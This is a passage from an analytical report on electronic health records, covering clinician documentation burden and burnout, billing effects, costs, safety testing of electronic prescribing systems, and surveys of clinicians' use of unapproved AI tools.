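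Record work is substantial even where billing matters less. At the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health service for veterans, observers watched 23 primary care clinicians during 211 visits. The clinicians spent 35% of face-to-face visit time on the EHR, according to *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, with individuals ranging from about 20% to more than 50%. Like the Alberta study, this suggests that American billing is not the whole problem.

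### Burnout as a measure of the burden

Surveys connect EHRs with burnout, a state of exhaustion and cynicism about work. In a 2016 paper, Tait Shanafelt and colleagues analysed a survey of more than 6,000 American doctors. Those who entered orders by computer had 29% higher odds of burnout, after adjustment for age, sex, specialty, practice setting and working hours. EHR use had no significant link with burnout once the analysis also accounted for electronic ordering. But adjusting for working hours may hide part of the effect, since EHRs could exhaust doctors by lengthening their hours.

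Later research points more consistently to after-hours use. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that links EHR use to burnout and finds a higher risk with after-hours use. These associations don't establish that EHR use causes burnout, because a doctor who is already exhausted may work more slowly and take more notes home.

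Reviews can also suggest a ranking of causes that the evidence doesn't support. In Karwoski and colleagues' review of 25 American surgical studies, 17 found that time demands contributed to burnout, 15 found that documentation did, eight messaging and four poor usability. But their table shows that only four studies assessed usability, and all four found that it contributed. The ranking reflects what researchers chose to ask about, so it cannot show that poor usability matters less than documentation.

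Burnout has also fallen, although work in the record did not get lighter over roughly the same years. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors with burnout fell from 53% in 2022 to 43.2% in 2024, as Berg (2025) reports in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home*. By 2025 it was nearly 42%, according to the AMA's *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%*. Burnout depends on too many other things, including the pandemic, to be a reliable measure of workload pressure.

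### Is record time falling?

The time-stamp studies mostly show that doctors spent more time in the EHR after 2019. Primary care doctors' EHR time was 6.5% higher from March 2020 to April 2022 than in the nine months before the pandemic, according to Healio's *Experts call on health systems, policymakers to ‘prioritize’ easing physician inbox burden* (2025). Surgeons' time rose by 5.2% and medical subspecialists' by 9.9%. *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* reports a 16.2% increase among cancer specialists, to nearly eight hours a week.

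Notes account for little of the recent growth in the time doctors spend on EHRs. AMA's *Why academic physicians are still “tethered” to the EHR* describes a study of academic primary care doctors in which EHR time rose by 28.4 minutes per eight hours of appointments. Orders took 23.1 minutes more, messages 14 and notes only 2.9, while some other tasks shrank. AI scribes mainly help with notes, which had the smallest of these three increases. They saved 13 minutes per eight clinic hours in the study reported in AusDoc's *AI scribes cut time spent note-taking by 10%, JAMA study suggests*.

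Patients have kept sending more messages through online portals, from an average of 0.99 each in 2020 to 2.5 in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports from an analysis of more than 2,000 hospitals and 47,000 clinics. The software makes this work possible, but patients also value the service. Healio reports no sign that the messages replaced telephone calls.

More recent survey data show no clear relief. In 2024, 22.5% of doctors told the AMA they spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal working hours, up from 20.9% in 2023. Doctors' total working week fell from 59 hours to 57.8 over the same period. Berg's figures come from nearly 18,000 responses at organisations that took part in the AMA's survey, and a change in which organisations took part could produce differences of this size.

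The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) runs a survey to track documentation burden over time. In April 2024, two-thirds of respondents disagreed that documentation had recently become less work, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMIA survey clinicians not seeing improvement in EHR documentation burden*. But AMIA's *TrendBurden* (2026) shows that responses fell from 1,253 in that first round to 308 in June 2026, so any trend between the rounds could come from a change in who answered.

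### Did electronic records raise the bills?

A hospital earns more from Medicare when its records show sicker patients, and a doctor earns more when a note supports a higher level of visit. An EHR can therefore raise income without any change in care. Some of the extra income may be legitimate, because rushed doctors using paper left out conditions that patients had. Some may come from upcoding, which means billing for more than the patient's condition or treatment justifies. Both raise average billed complexity, so a rise in that average doesn't distinguish between them.

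Early figures raised suspicion that electronic records were increasing billing. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites a 2012 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that between 2001 and 2010 use of the top two billing codes for office visits increased by 17%, and use of the top code for emergency visits by 21%. Medicare payments also grew by 47% at institutions that received EHR incentives, compared with 32% at hospitals without EHRs. But most of that decade passed before HITECH, and the subsidy studies showed that hospitals that adopted early differed from the rest in size and resources, so their payments might have grown faster anyway.

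Researchers who compared adopters more carefully disagree. Adler-Milstein and Jha reported in 2014 that hospitals with new EHRs increased their Medicare billing at about the same rate as similar hospitals without them. *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology* describes the research as mixed. It cites a study by Ganju and colleagues, who found that billed complexity rose after hospitals adopted electronic ordering, but that Medicare's recovery audits, in which contractors reclaim improper payments, curbed the rise. If audits reduce the effect, some of the extra billing was probably hard to defend, although audits can also deter hospitals from claiming what they are owed.

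The timing of other reforms makes the period after HITECH especially hard to interpret. In January 2011, just as the incentive payments began, CMS increased the number of secondary diagnoses that a hospital could list on a claim from nine to 24. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* points out that new value-based payment programmes gave hospitals another reason to record more illness. Patients would therefore have looked sicker in Medicare's records after 2011 even if no hospital had bought an EHR.

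Whether the extra billing was honest matters less for the argument about workload, because either way someone has to record the conditions that support a higher payment. Often the doctor does this, partly in the evening, and the hospital gets the revenue.

### The cost puzzle

Supporters of HITECH expected EHRs to save money. A widely cited 2005 report from RAND, a research institute, forecast savings of up to $81 billion a year. Jaan Sidorov objected that RAND seemed to assume EHRs would replace all of a doctor's clerical staff, when employers usually gave those staff other work.

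In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012) used hospital accounts from 1996 to 2009 to compare each hospital's operating costs before and after it adopted an EHR. Costs did not fall on average, and they often rose with more advanced systems.

The average combines very different results from different places. In areas where local industry used a lot of information technology, costs were 3.4% lower from the third year after adoption of a basic EHR. They were 2.2% lower for advanced systems, though that result is less certain. Elsewhere costs rose by up to 4% and were still higher after six years.

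Dranove and colleagues attribute the gap to complementary investment. An EHR saves little if a hospital keeps its old routines. The hospital has to redesign the work, connect the departments and train the staff, which is easier where it can hire people who have done it before. Manufacturers and other service firms had gone through the same delay with computers in the 1980s. Experience inside the hospital also helped with advanced systems, but hospitals without it caught up within three years.

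This interpretation assumes that costs in technology-rich areas were not already following a different trend for some unrelated reason. Hospitals in those areas differ from others in many ways, and although Dranove's team checked the result with other methods, they could not assign EHRs at random. The data also end before the subsidies began, so they cover only hospitals that chose to adopt without them. Hospitals that adopted under pressure from HITECH may have been less prepared.

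Later studies are more favourable. *The Value of Electronic Health Records*, a systematic review of research since HITECH, reports some financial improvement in most of the studies that measured it. In one, costs rose during installation and returned to their earlier level after six months. But CEPR argues that few studies count the full cost of upgrades and of repeatedly retraining the workforce. Hospital accounts also omit unpaid work at home, so a hospital can save money while its doctors work longer.

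The best defence of EHRs is therefore that much of the early burden came from the transition, which the delayed savings support, and that payment rules the software did not create made it worse, which the international comparison supports. If so, hospitals could reduce the burden without replacing the software, and some evidence suggests they can. Physicians Practice (2025) describes a medical practice that gave its doctors protected time for EHR work. Their after-hours use fell by nearly 25 minutes a week and stayed lower for the rest of the study. The practice also reported an 81% fall in burnout, but researchers did not measure burnout at the comparison practices. In a study that Karwoski and colleagues cite, the proportion of clinicians with burnout fell from 32% to 23% among 1,010 who took part in personalised EHR retraining.

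## What safety tests of electronic records found, and when

Making patients safer was one of the main reasons for buying electronic records, and it might justify longer evenings at the computer. Most of the safety research concerns electronic ordering, in which a doctor enters a prescription on screen and the software can warn of an allergy, an overdose or a clash with another drug. Researchers published two serious warnings about such systems in 2005, four years before Congress voted to subsidise them. The first large national study to track the safety of installed systems over time appeared in 2020, when almost every hospital already had such a system.

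### Two warnings in 2005

In March 2005, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues described 22 ways an ordering system made mistakes easier at one teaching hospital, in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*. Between 2002 and 2004 they surveyed 261 junior doctors, who made up 88% of the system's users, and also interviewed and shadowed staff. The system scattered a patient's drugs over several displays, so doctors couldn't see them all together. Doctors mistook a display of the pharmacy's stock for advice about doses. Reminders to renew antibiotics were on paper charts, and doctors working on screen ignored them. Three-quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing each of these risks, which Koppel and colleagues took to mean that the risks arose at least weekly.

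The study counted risks of error, not injured patients, and did not compare the system with paper. Supporters of the technology quickly replied because they worried that hospitals would use the findings as a reason to delay. They objected that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it, according to American Medical News (2005). Carolyn Clancy, who directed the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, said that one hospital's experience with one product might not apply to the whole industry. But she also said, four years before HITECH, that testing products before they went on sale and adapting them to each clinical setting would minimise the problems.

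The second warning was a rise in deaths. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which had installed a commercial ordering system throughout the building in six days. In the 13 months before the installation, 39 of 1,394 transferred children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other factors linked to death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before, with a plausible range of 1.94 to 5.55.

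### Why the Pittsburgh result is hard to interpret

Han and colleagues used a before-and-after design, which compares the same place at two times. This design isolates the software's effect only if nothing else that affects survival changed in between. Otherwise, the effects of the software and the other changes are mixed together, which is called confounding.

*Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a 2006 letter to the journal by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, listed the many changes that the Pittsburgh study itself described. Staff could no longer send orders until the child was present and on the admissions system. The hospital moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one. Doctors were further from nurses while writing orders, and many people's roles changed. Han and colleagues also reported that entering an order took longer than writing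 one by hand. Any of these changes could delay a critically ill child's treatment.

Sicker patients are a less likely explanation, because adjusting for the factors the researchers measured raised the odds ratio from about 2.4 to 3.28. Based on those factors, the later children should have had a better chance of survival. But the five-month period was too short to cover every season, and staff were still learning the system throughout.

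The confounding matters more for judging the software than the rollout. A hospital about to switch needs to know how the whole package will affect its patients, including new rules about registration and the pharmacy. Schneider and colleagues similarly concluded that care processes and the technology are too closely connected to consider separately.

Another children's intensive care unit prepared differently, according to Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg (2006) in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*. Staff used standard order sets to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Mortality did not change in the 13 months after installation. Del Beccaro and colleagues considered the lessons of the earlier problems essential to this result.

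A 303-bed academic children's hospital did even better after it started electronic ordering in November 2007. Its adjusted death rate fell by 20%, with a plausible range from 0.8% to 40%. But this was another before-and-after comparison, with a baseline that began in 2001, so other improvements in children's care could have contributed. Such confounding weakens the evidence for the software here, as it does the evidence against it in Pittsburgh.

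### What was known when the subsidies began

A 1998 study led by David Bates found that electronic ordering reduced serious medication errors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that rates hospitals, cites the study in its *Factsheet* (2026).

Brigham and Women's was unusual because its parent organisation, Partners, was one of a few that had long built their own software, with programmers and clinicians working together. Most hospitals that later took HITECH money bought a commercial product. Colicchio (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, adds that reviews of research from before HITECH reported mostly positive results, which became the basis for the subsidies. Many of the studies reviewed used short before-and-after designs and a small, inconsistent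 set of measures. Journals may also have been less likely to publish negative results.

Researchers had tested electronic records before the subsidies. In 2008, when 9% of hospitals had a basic EHR by the strict definition, there was evidence of both benefit and harm, much of it from single hospitals. There was little evidence about how safely commercial systems worked across ordinary hospitals. The first step of the argument therefore holds only if it is narrowed to the claim that this broader evidence was scarce.

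### A test with simulated patients

In 2009, the same year as HITECH, researchers at Brigham and Women's and the University of Utah released a safety test of electronic ordering, which the Leapfrog Group runs as part of its voluntary hospital survey. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how the test works.

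A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, each with an age, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, and enters them in its own EHR as if they were real. A clinician who knows the system then orders drugs for them. Many of the orders are dangerous, and experts based almost all of these on real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The clinician records whether the software warns about each order, blocks it or lets it through.

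The score is the number of dangerous orders that set off a correct warning or block, divided by the number that should have. If the hospital doesn't stock a drug, that order drops out of the calculation. If the software has no function for catching a certain kind of error, orders with that error count as misses.

A hospital could try to cheat by turning on every possible warning, so the test includes harmless orders as controls. Hospitals that report too many warnings on these orders, or take more than six hours, are disqualified. Fewer than 1% are disqualified each year. Each hospital also gets a slightly different version of the test.

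The test separates basic checks from advanced ones. A basic check requires little more than the order and a list, such as the patient's allergies or other drugs. An advanced check requires the software to combine the order with facts such as poor kidney function, old age or a diagnosis that makes the drug unsafe.

Only 157 hospitals took the test in 2009. The test covers just one part of what an EHR does, and it measures whether a warning appears but not whether a busy doctor heeds it.

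### What the Institute of Medicine asked for in 2011

In late 2011, the first year of HITECH payments, the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the government, reviewed the safety of health software and found that EHRs had not yet brought the expected improvement in medication safety. As Classen and colleagues recount, it recommended that health care organisations keep testing the safety of their software in actual use, a practice common in other industries but rare in health care. The institute was particularly concerned that hospitals bought EHRs and drug-safety tools from separate companies and could largely set them up as they chose. It singled out the simulated-patient test as an existing initiative.

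The institute also asked Congress to create an independent federal body to investigate deaths and injuries connected with health software, but Congress did not do so in the following decade. Hospitals could not always tell others about the problems they found because, according to Colicchio, most vendor contracts contained clauses that hampered sharing information about usability and safety problems.

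The government did support self-assessment checklists, the SAFER guides, which recommend the simulated-patient test among other measures. In 2022, 11 years after the first subsidies, CMS began to require hospitals to attest each year that they had reviewed the guides. A hospital can review the guides without fixing any problems, and the simulated-patient test remained voluntary.

### What certification checked and missed

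Certification was the one test that every subsidised system had to pass. Authorised testing bodies examined each vendor's product before hospitals installed it. They did not assess how a hospital then set the product up, because testing every installation was impractical, according to Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. The programme also required real-world testing, but Co and colleagues say the evaluations after installation "were never effective".

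Certification required vendors to test usability, meaning how easily and accurately people could work with the software. Colicchio cites an evaluation that found serious gaps in this testing. Vendors did not have to use a representative group of users or real clinical scenarios, and the tests did not simulate the changes hospitals make when they configure the software. A vendor could meet the requirement without learning whether a junior doctor on a ward would choose the wrong dose. Subbe, Kinderlerer and Jani (2026), in *Digital solutions in acute medicine*, cite comparisons in which the same task took up to nine times as long in one commercial EHR as in another.

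Some vendors also abused the certification system. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold EHRs mainly to doctors' offices, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims by the US Justice Department that it had falsely obtained certification. Certified software had to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The department alleged that the company had typed only the 16 codes needed for the test into its software. A vendor that knows the questions in advance can pass a test this way, which is a good reason to vary them, as the Leapfrog Group does.

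In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid company in return for using its EHR to influence doctors' prescribing. It did this through the same kind of on-screen alert that is supposed to protect patients. A technical test would not have caught the problem, because the alert worked as its designers intended. Someone would have had to ask who had paid for the advice and whether it was medically sound.

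### Deaths as hospitals went electronic

Researchers began to study mortality across hundreds of hospitals while the subsidies were being paid. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared hospitals that adopted EHRs with hospitals that did not, across 708 hospitals from 2000 to 2007. After adoption, mortality within 30 days was slightly lower, by 0.182%, and patients went home about a tenth of a day sooner. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the single-hospital studies, but the adopting hospitals had chosen to adopt without subsidies, and the results appeared four years after HITECH.

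Simple comparisons between hospitals can mislead. *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care* (Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues, 2016) found that patients in six states had the lowest rates of death and readmission at hospitals with full EHRs, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences between the patients and hospitals. The Medicare study of hospitals that switched EHRs found no change in deaths or safety events, but its safety measure combined ten kinds of adverse event, so it could have missed a rise in just one of them.

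The most influential study of deaths used data from 2008 to 2013, when adoption was fastest. In *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) counted how many basic EHR functions each hospital had, instead of only whether it had an EHR. At the start of the study period, each function was associated with a 30-day death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. The rate then fell by 0.09 points a year for each of those functions as it matured, and by 0.21 points a year for each function a hospital added during the study.

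On these figures, a function's initial disadvantage would disappear in about 15 months. That fits the idea that new software is risky at first and becomes safer as staff learn and repair it. In a university announcement (UCSF, 2018), Adler-Milstein said of EHRs, "Our study shows they are improving care."

The estimates are large enough to warrant caution. MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* gives the average hospital's starting point as 5.7 functions and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions. If each function lowered the rate by 0.09 points a year, the rate would fall by about 2.6 points in five years, or nearly a fifth of all deaths. A few basic record functions are unlikely to have done that alone, and hospitals that built up their EHRs were probably improving in other ways too. The higher death rate at the start is equally uncertain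 evidence of harm, since hospitals with more functions may have treated sicker patients than the adjustments could capture.

In June 2026, Subbe and colleagues still described the evidence on EHRs and mortality as inconsistent and dependent on context. They called for EHRs to be monitored after installation, as regulators monitor medicines.

### Test scores from 2009 to 2018

The simulated-patient test gave clearer evidence about drug safety, but it came late. Classen and colleagues analysed results from 2,314 hospitals and found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. After nearly a decade of subsidised adoption, the typical system still missed about a third of the dangerous orders. Scores rose from 69.8% to 85.6% on basic checks and from 29.6% to 46.1% on advanced ones. Software caught almost every order for a drug to which the patient was allergic, but only a third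 of the orders that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis.

The number of hospitals taking the test grew to 1,812 in 2018, so the averages for different years describe different sets of hospitals. Hospitals that volunteer for the test probably care more about safety than the rest, and Classen and colleagues expect that true national performance was worse.

In a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues, each five-point rise in a hospital's test score was associated with four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. Co and colleagues, who cite the study, give the relative reduction as 43%. That relationship cannot hold across the whole range of scores, because a 30-point difference would then mean 97% fewer such injuries. Hospitals that set up their warnings carefully may also prevent errors in other ways. The test is a reasonable measure of one safeguard but a poor basis for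 predicting how many injuries a hospital will have.

The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores, and for each of the nine leading products, at least one hospital using it got a perfect score, so choosing a better vendor would not have solved the problem. Doctors' opinions of the software were also only weakly related to its safety scores. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) matched the test scores of 112 hospitals with a survey of 5,689 doctors. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a safety score only 1.1 points higher, while the hospitals' scores ranged from about 30% to 97%.

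### The same product in 358 hospitals

Co and colleagues looked for the source of the variation by testing Medi-Span, a widely used product that supplies the drug rules that trigger an EHR's warnings. They first ran the test on the product alone with every warning switched on, then compared the result with scores from hospitals that used it.

| Dangerous orders caught | Product alone, all warnings on | Average hospital, 2018 |
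|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Clash with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Unsafe for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Wrong route into the body | 50% | 95.3% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |
| Overall score | 94% | 65.7% |

In 2018, individual hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24.2% to 100%. Across 358 hospitals between 2017 and 2019, the EHR vendor explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Even in one health system whose 16 hospitals used the same EHR and drug rules, scores in 2024 ranged from 26% to 89%.

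Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, which has an interest in showing that hospitals are at fault. The 94% is also not a realistic target for hospitals, which turn warnings off because doctors who see too many begin to ignore them all, including the important ones. This problem didn't affect the product's score because nobody had to work with it during the test.

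Local changes can also make a system safer than the unmodified product. The cancer drug vincristine should be injected into a vein and can kill if injected into the spine. Some hospitals removed the spinal route from the ordering screen so that doctors cannot choose it. This helps explain why the average hospital did far better than the unmodified product at preventing wrong-route errors.

### What public results changed

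Repeated testing seems to make hospitals improve, at least when the results are public. In 2017 the Leapfrog Group gave its top label to hospitals that scored 50% or more and a weaker one to those just below. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) compared hospitals just above and just below 50%, which should have been much alike apart from the label. Over the following year, those that narrowly missed the top label improved by 8.4 points more than those that narrowly earned it, though the plausible range ran from almost nothing to 16.8. The clear gains were in basic checks, which hospitals may be able to switch on quickly.

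Participation has kept growing, to almost 3,000 hospitals in 2024. That year, 88.1% met the standard for electronic ordering, according to the Leapfrog Group's *Fall 2024 Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade Shows Significant Progress in Patient Safety* (2024). Under the current standard, doctors must enter at least 85% of drug orders electronically, and the system must warn about at least 60% of common, serious errors, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses up to 40% of them.

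In November 2026 Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog over its overall hospital grades, alleging that it had passed off unvetted penalties as the work of experts (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over 'bogus' hospital grades*). Because Leapfrog is a private group and its safety test is voluntary, the test depends on hospitals' goodwill, which the dispute over the grades could reduce.

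### Which harms a test before rollout could have caught

Testing could have found many of these problems before the software was used with real patients. Vendors could have watched junior doctors prescribe for patients with complicated drug lists and discovered the confusing displays that Koppel and colleagues described. The simulated-patient test needs no real patients either, so a hospital could run it on its own settings shortly before switching over and fix the gaps. In Pittsburgh, rehearsing an emergency transfer would probably have revealed that nobody could order drugs until the child was on the admissions system. A vendor can run the first of these tests alone, but the other two have to take place in the hospital, after it has configured the software and decided how people will work with it.

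Other harms take months of ordinary use to appear. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (Amato, Salazar and Hickman, 2017) analysed more than 1,300 reports of electronic ordering errors. Common problems included wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders that never reached the right place. A test might catch some of these, but a misdirected order can depend on how a particular pharmacy, ward and computer network interact on a particular day. Amato and colleagues could assign a cause in only 31% of cases. At Weill Cornell in New York, prescribing errors fell over the two years after a change of EHR, but one kind, the use of unsafe abbreviations, rose at first and then declined as staff refined the system, according to Miake-Lye and colleagues.

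No test before rollout can detect a small effect on mortality, and a single hospital usually can't either. If the new system in Pittsburgh had raised deaths among transferred children from 2.8% to 3.5%, an increase of a quarter, researchers would have needed nearly 10,000 children from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The hospital received about 1,300 such children a year, so each group would have taken more than seven years to collect. A phased rollout across many hospitals would give an answer much sooner.

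A good result can also become outdated as hospitals update their software, change their settings and add new drugs, so Classen and colleagues recommend repeating the test at least every year and after upgrades. Co and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI that advises on prescribing, because its performance can vary with each hospital's data and drift even when nobody changes the settings. They doubt that the central laboratories some researchers have proposed for certifying medical AI could replace testing and continuous monitoring in each hospital.

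## What surveys say about who uses unapproved AI and why

A hospital can't test an AI tool that it doesn't know its staff are using. Most of the evidence on unapproved use comes from surveys, in which 17% to 98% of respondents admit to it, depending largely on whom the researchers asked and what they counted. It is harder to tell whether workload drives this use, because few surveys measure both in the same people.

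### How common unapproved use is

Wolters Kluwer (2026), which publishes medical reference tools, commissioned a survey of 518 people at American hospitals and health systems, about half of them clinicians and half administrators. The market research firm CITE Research conducted it in December 2025. According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, 17% said they had used an unauthorised AI tool, and 41% knew of colleagues who had. One in ten had used one in direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer gave no response rate with these results. It also has a commercial interest in them, because it sells hospitals its own AI product and advertises it alongside the findings.

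The gap between 17% and 41% could exist even if nobody hid their use, because several people can know of the same user. If 17% of staff use unapproved tools and each person knows the habits of three colleagues, about 43% will know of at least one user. Some people probably do hide their use, though. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it.

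The highest figure comes from *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026), in which 43 of 44 respondents had used AI for work in the previous six months. The survey went out in one email to about 2,000 medical students, doctors and advanced practice staff (such as nurse practitioners) in Tucson, Arizona, so the response rate was about 2.2%. Depending on how many of the nonrespondents had used AI, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to almost 100%. The survey also counted a very wide range of tools, including the grammar checker Grammarly and Google's AI search. All 43 still counted as users after Pungitore and Mosier excluded the one tool that the institution provided, a scribe, but nobody had told respondents how to distinguish approved tools from unapproved ones.

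The survey of hospitalists by Bagla and colleagues is much more informative about the place it covers, an academic hospital in Atlanta. They reminded staff for three weeks, by email and in person, and 54 of 70 replied. Of these, 36 (67%) used AI in clinical work. The rate among all 70 would be between 51% and 74%, depending on how many of the 16 who didn't reply used AI. The hospital had neither endorsed nor blocked any AI tool, so these clinicians were using unvetted tools but weren't breaking a ban.

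Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, asked 1,005 British GPs in January 2025 whether they had ever purposely used generative AI in any aspect of clinical practice. 25% said yes, up from 20% a year earlier. The GPs belonged to an online network for doctors, and each received a £7.50 voucher. The survey closed once about 1,000 people had finished it, so it has no ordinary response rate. Only 11% of the GPs said their employer had encouraged them to use these tools, and 95% had received no training from their employer.

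Survey figures from early 2025 are probably far too low now. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that between 2025 and 2026, weekly use of AI at work rose from 38% to 74% among doctors and from 46% to 70% among nurses. These figures include approved tools, and some of the growth must come from employers buying them.

Some staff also put patients' privacy at risk. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare* reports a Black Book Market Research survey in which 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the past month. Among those using unapproved AI, 17% said they sometimes or often included information that identified a patient, and another 27% said they rarely did but might do so by accident.

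### Why people say they use it

Speed was the most common reason for using unapproved AI in Wolters Kluwer's survey, cited by 45% of one group and 51% of the other. About a third of respondents overall cited better functionality or the lack of an approved tool, though clinicians cited curiosity slightly more often than that. Only about 88 of the 518 respondents had used an unapproved tool, so if only those users were asked for their reasons, each group's percentages are based on about 40 people.

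Petersson and colleagues analysed a survey completed by 357 Swedish doctors. A polling company had invited 557 and paid about $148 to each doctor who completed it. One question was "What has mainly influenced your decision to use or not use AI?" The survey had no question about approval. The researchers noticed only while sorting the answers that many doctors were describing unapproved tools, and started the analysis again. They did not count how many doctors gave each reason.

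Several Swedish respondents described using AI to do their work better. One doctor used ChatGPT to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand, and another used it to suggest diagnoses for rare conditions. Nurses interviewed for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence* pointed more directly to workload, including night work, documentation and their hospitals' demands for research. One called generative AI "the only 'research mentor' I can hire for free".

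Such answers show that people value saving time, but almost anyone would like to finish sooner, so they don't show that busier people are more likely to start using unapproved AI. Suppose a hospital has 100 overloaded doctors and 100 with manageable workloads, and 20 in each group use an unapproved tool. If half the users in each group say they want to work faster, speed will probably be the survey's leading reason, even though the overloaded doctors were no more likely to use the tool.

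Lack of time can also keep people from starting to use AI. Four of the 18 hospitalists in Atlanta who did not use AI gave time constraints as a reason. Some of the Swedish doctors, all of them AI users, complained that they had little time to learn how and when to use it. Surveys of users alone will miss the people who were too busy to try AI.

### Whether busier clinicians use AI more

The Tucson survey measured how respondents' work was divided, not how much work they had. Pungitore and Mosier asked people what percentage of their work was clinical, administrative, research, study or teaching, then compared those at or above the median for each category with those below it. Respondents with a larger clinical share often used AI for help with diagnosis and clinical decisions.

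But the percentage of time a doctor spends on patients doesn't measure workload. A doctor who spends half of a 70-hour week on patients does 35 hours of clinical work, while a colleague who spends 80% of a 30-hour week on patients does 24. The median clinical share in Tucson was 65%, so the colleague would fall in the survey's high group despite having the lighter week. People also have more chances to use AI for tasks they do often. Half the respondents spent 1% of their time or less on research, so it's not surprising that they didn't use AI for it.

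The Atlanta survey has the same limitation, and its result is in the opposite direction. Among hospitalists who spent all their time on clinical work, 18 of 31 used AI, compared with 18 of 23 who also had other duties. With so few respondents, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, come closest to a real test. In autumn 2025 they surveyed 961 doctors in four regions of China about their patient numbers, night shifts, burnout and use of generative AI. On AI, they asked only whether the doctors used such tools in their work, and the possible answers were "mostly", "occasionally", "rarely" and "never".

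| Group of doctors | Used generative AI "mostly" or "occasionally" |
|---|---|
| 1–20 patients a week | 63% |
| 21–50 patients a week | 58% |
| 51 or more patients a week | 62% |
| No night shifts | 59% |
| 1–2 night shifts a week | 63% |
| 3 or more night shifts a week | 50% |
| Little or no pressure to produce research | 57% |
| High pressure to produce research | 68% |
| Without burnout | 60% |
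| With burnout | 61% |

Doctors with more patients did not use AI more. Those who worked the most nights used it least, and a quarter of them never used it. After adjustment for age, specialty, workload and other factors, doctors who never used AI had about the same odds of burnout as the heaviest users, though their odds could plausibly be anywhere from 40% lower to twice as high.

The burnout result could hide an effect of workload. If exhausted doctors turn to AI and it then relieves them, a survey taken at a single time might find no link. This explains the patient numbers less well. If AI saved time, heavy users might see more patients and so look busier, even if workload had nothing to do with why they started, but the figures don't show this pattern. However, the comparisons in the table don't adjust for specialty, and 50 patients a week may be a light load in one specialty and a heavy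 one in another.

Pressure to produce research was the exception. Generative AI can search the literature and help draft a paper, but it can't take over a night shift. People may turn to AI when they have too much of the work it can do, and being busy in general may have little effect. This claim is narrower than the argument's third step. The evidence for it is also weak, because ambitious researchers may both feel more pressure and take more interest in new technology.

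The survey had no question about whether a hospital had approved the tool, so it tests whether workload is correlated with AI use in general. It cannot show whether overloaded staff are more willing to skip the approval process.

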